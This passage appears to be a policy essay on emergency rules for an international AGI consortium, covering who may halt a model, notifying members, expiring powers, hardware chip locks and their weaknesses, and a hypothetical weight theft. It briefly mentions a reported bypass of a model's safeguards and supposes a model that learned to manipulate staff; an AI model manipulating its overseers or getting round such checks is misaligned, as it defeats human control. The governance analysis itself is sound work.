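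National laws offer little to copy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. The financial rescues suggest seven rules that a consortium could adopt in advance. The numbers in them are illustrative.

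### A small group that can act at once

The IMF's directors had almost no time to consider the Mexican loan in 1995, whereas the Federal Reserve could rely on a three-member subcommittee to open swap lines in 2008. A consortium could set up a similar group, with five people from different member countries always on call. Any two of them could keep a model switched off for up to seven days.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for halting dangerous AI development, has a comparable clause. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits on training immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it by consensus.

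The people running a model may notice a problem before any official does. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a plan for a project run by the US government alone, would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run. The request would go to one person on duty, who would be kept away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and more senior people would have to approve a longer halt. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that someone could use this power for sabotage, but expects the one-hour limit to reduce the risk.

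A small group is also easier for the host to dominate. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) studied online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens and can delegate their votes. In the median case, the largest delegate controlled about 42 percent of the delegated votes, even though participation was formally open. A consortium can limit the damage a dominated group could do by letting it stop a model but not release the model's weights. The group could still be too deferential to stop anything, so the votes of two members should be enough to stop a model.

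### Who loses access, and who hears about it?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its most capable models. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

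Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around one model's safeguards, and argued that the flaw was minor. It had a commercial reason to think so, but outsiders could not weigh the government's case because the government never published it. Global access was back by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Perez notes that Anthropic had first trained a filter to block the bypass.

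An order like this could cut off every other member of the consortium in one evening, leaving them as powerless as the countries that the Federal Reserve turned down in 2008. To prevent this, the consortium could publish the grounds for suspending a member, such as failing a security inspection or using the model to attack another member. A suspended member would get written reasons within a day and could appeal to the board.

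Published criteria can still be vague. The Federal Reserve applied the phrase "systemically important" to Brazil but not to India. A host can also say its evidence is too secret to share. A right to written reasons and an appeal would probably protect members more than the criteria would, provided some people from other countries had clearance to see the evidence.

Members that keep their access also need to know what is happening. Britain had to rely on Washington for news of the recent weaknesses in cryptography. A consortium could require one short message to all members at once, covering what has happened, what the group has ordered and when the board will meet. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than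 one hour.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than speed. If the emergency is a theft, a message to member governments would tip off a thief with an informant in one of them, even if it left out the technical details. The group could be allowed to delay the message by up to 24 hours if all five agreed, so that the host could not withhold it alone.

### Powers that run out

The exemption the IMF created for Greece in 2010 stayed in its rules until 2016. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), which compares emergency controls on blockchains with those in democracies, warns that extraordinary powers can persist through repeated renewals.

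Much depends on who can renew emergency powers. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it (Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*), so the person using the powers can also extend them. The Cato Institute wants new emergencies to end within about 20 days unless Congress approves them. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004), written after the 2001 attacks, went further and proposed that each renewal require a larger majority than the last. Emergency powers could then last long only if some of the government's opponents also thought them necessary.

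In a consortium, the group's orders would end after seven days unless the board renewed them. A host could try to get around the limit by declaring a new emergency every week, so a second order based on the same evidence should need a board vote. A harder problem is that a halt could expire while the danger remained, so halts need to be easier to renew than other emergency measures.

### Promises to test and records to keep

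Promises of spare chips or expert help could prove as useless as the BIS's $10 billion offer to Mexico. A consortium would need a team ready to investigate and computers outside the host country that could take over essential services, such as those for hospitals. It should also switch the services over to those computers once a year as a test.

Such a reserve would be expensive. The draft superintelligence treaty puts the 2025 price of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, so 10,000 would have cost a little over $300 million, excluding buildings and power. Members could use the chips for ordinary work and give them up in an emergency. Keeping a working model at a second site would also give thieves a second target. Encrypting the weights there, with several members holding the keys, would reduce that risk but slow the switch.

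Members also need to find out afterwards what happened, and sooner than the five years that readers of the Federal Reserve's 2008 transcript had to wait. A consortium could automatically copy its computer logs and orders to several members as soon as an emergency began. The board would get a full account within 30 days, and the public would get one after a fixed period, without details that could help an attacker.

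Officials who expect their records to be published may make decisions by phone, which leaves gaps in the files. Even the confidential IMF files that Stone read had such gaps. Computer logs are harder to avoid. They record who stopped a model, who used it and what left the building, but not why a minister wanted it done.

### Locks that the host cannot open alone

Other countries could not overrule the Federal Reserve in 2008, but manufacturers could, in principle, build AI chips that give several countries control over how they are used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces rules about the chip's use. A group of states could set those rules together.

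*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a possible system in which the main states each hold a digital key and the chips accept new rules only if all of them sign. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would lock if nothing replaced it. A majority of the states could extend the existing rules, so no single state could threaten to shut down the system. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the chips would not need an internet connection, because people could deliver the signed updates by other means.

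The scheme works better against slow betrayal than in a sudden emergency. If the rules last three months, members that refused to renew them might wait weeks for the chips to lock. According to the proposal itself, the cases might not, at first, resist someone with unlimited access to the chips, and the host would have such access to most of them. If the host secretly broke the locks on its own chips and then refused to sign new rules for everyone else's, the others could end up worse off than with no locks. A state that could make its own chips could also leave by building new ones without locks, but this would give the others time to react.

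Forethought's kill switches would act faster, but Hastings-Woodhouse recommends cutting the data centre off from outside networks to protect the weights, which would rule out a remote switch. Under her plan, even the US President would have to order a halt through someone on site. Foreign governments would need their own people in the building, and the host's police could remove them.

### Why stopping should be easier than starting

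Anyone may press the red stop button on an escalator. Perez describes a man who fell on one in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders walked past the button for more than twenty minutes, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without good reason can also injure people. Making a stop easy to trigger therefore carries risks, but a needless halt is still easier to undo than a mistaken release.

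One way to reflect this difference is to require more agreement for decisions that are harder to reverse or easier to abuse.

| Emergency decision | Who could order it | Limit without a board vote |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run, or switch a model off for everyone | Any technician | One hour |
| Keep it stopped | Any two of the five | Seven days |
| Suspend one member's access | Any four of the five | Seven days |
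| Give new users access over the internet | Any four of the five | Seven days |
| Release the weights | Nobody | Always needs two-thirds of the board |

A halt has to apply to everyone, including the host. Otherwise the host could cut off foreign users, keep using the model itself, and call that a halt. The fourth row covers cases in which defenders urgently need a model to fix weaknesses in their software. The consortium could withdraw the access later, but it couldn't take back what the users had learned.

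Perez gives some support for making stops easier. The study used two language models to classify reports of AI harm, and they identified no stop in about 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. But a collection of harmful incidents will contain few needless stops, so it cannot show how common those would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that technicians raise 50 false alarms a year. The group clears 45 of them within an hour, and the other five halts last the full seven days. The total delay is

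45 × 1 hour + 5 × 7 days ≈ 37 days

Nearly all of the 37 days of halted time comes from the five long halts, so letting any technician stop a run for an hour adds very little delay. But if a rival outside the consortium is three months behind and never stops, losing 37 days would use up about 40 percent of the consortium's lead. The rival could also plant false evidence of a theft to cause a halt.

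Halts should therefore be easy to start but harder to prolong. For example, a third of the board's votes could extend a halt for the first month, half for the second, and two-thirds for each month after that. Extending a member's suspension would take two-thirds from the first renewal. The weakness is that a run could eventually resume while a large minority still thought it dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead require staff to convince the board that a run is safe before resuming it. Her rule is better if the consortium has no close rival, but otherwise it could give the lead to a project that takes fewer precautions.

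### A suspected theft at 1 a.m.

In a hypothetical consortium, the host has 30 percent of the votes and 80 percent of the chips. At 1:00 a.m. on a Tuesday, monitoring software at the main data centre shows that a very large file has gone to an unknown address. The file could be the model's weights or a misdirected backup. The board needs 72 hours' notice, so it cannot meet before Friday.

With no emergency rule, the night staff phone their managers, who phone the host's security agency. Nobody has the authority to switch off the model on the consortium's behalf. If everyone waits for the board, an intruder who is still inside has three more days to copy files. More likely, the host acts without the board and the other members find out later.

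Under host discretion, a minister orders the model switched off at 1:40, which is sensible and faster than any board could act. But the minister also bars all foreign staff from the building and tells only two close allies. On Wednesday the host's intelligence agency uses the model to break into servers in another country, where the agency thinks the copy is. On Friday the board has to approve all of this after the fact, with only the host's logs as evidence.

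With delegated power, a technician stops the model at 1:05. Two members of the group, from different countries, extend the halt at 1:45. By 2:00 every member has been notified, and copies of the logs are on their way to three of them. The host's agency asks to use the model to search for the stolen copy, but two of the five refuse because they fear an attack on a country that had nothing to do with the theft. The board meets early on Friday, four days before the group's power expires. If engineers find on Wednesday that the file was only a backup, the group can end the halt at once, and the model will have been stopped by mistake for about a day and a half.

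| | No emergency rule | Host discretion | Delegated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first? | Nobody with authority | The host's government | A technician, then the group |
| Who knows by 2 a.m.? | The staff and the host | The host and two allies | Every member |
| What can be undone? | Not the extra copying | The shutdown, but not the break-in | The shutdown, but not a leaked warning |

None of the three versions recovers weights that had already left by 1:00. Delegated power isn't much faster than host discretion. Its advantage is that other members know about the emergency and can stop the host from using it to justify a break-in. Their refusal could be a mistake, though, if the search would have found the copy before the thief moved it.

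### What if the host ignores the rules?

Rules can change how much the host gains by breaking them, even if they can't prevent it from doing so. A host with 80 percent of the chips could do in the third version what it did in the second, because nobody on the board could physically stop the host's agency from using the model. The IMF's treatment of its own lending rule in 2010 also gives reason to doubt that rules would hold in an emergency.

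Suppose acting alone is worth 50 units to the host and waiting three days for the board is worth 10. Breaking the rules then gains the host 40. If the other members have an even chance of proving what it did, and would then impose a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 10, so the host goes ahead. Now suppose the standing group offers a fast, lawful response worth 45 to the host. Breaking the rules then gains it only 5, and the same expected penalty deters it.

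In this example the fast procedure does more than the penalty. Permanent swap lines had a similar effect in 2020, because central banks with access to them had little need for a new rescue. A fast procedure also removes the excuse that there is no time to consult everyone, which Washington could fairly claim in 1995. A host could not use that excuse for ignoring a group able to act within an hour, and the logs held by other members would make the breach hard to deny.

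Evidence and public argument sometimes constrain powerful states, as they did in the dispute over the Security Council's blacklists. But the most intense part of that dispute lasted from 2006 to 2012, and an AGI consortium might not have that long in an emergency.

Rules will do least when the host wants something the other members would refuse even if they could vote immediately, such as a military advantage over them. Only the consequences of acting alone could then restrain the host, and nobody has worked out in detail what those should be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to respond to violations of an international halt, including how to escalate and how to calm a dispute through private channels, among its questions for future research. Consortium members would have to agree on their responses before the first breach, because afterwards some of them would depend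 on the host to restore their access.
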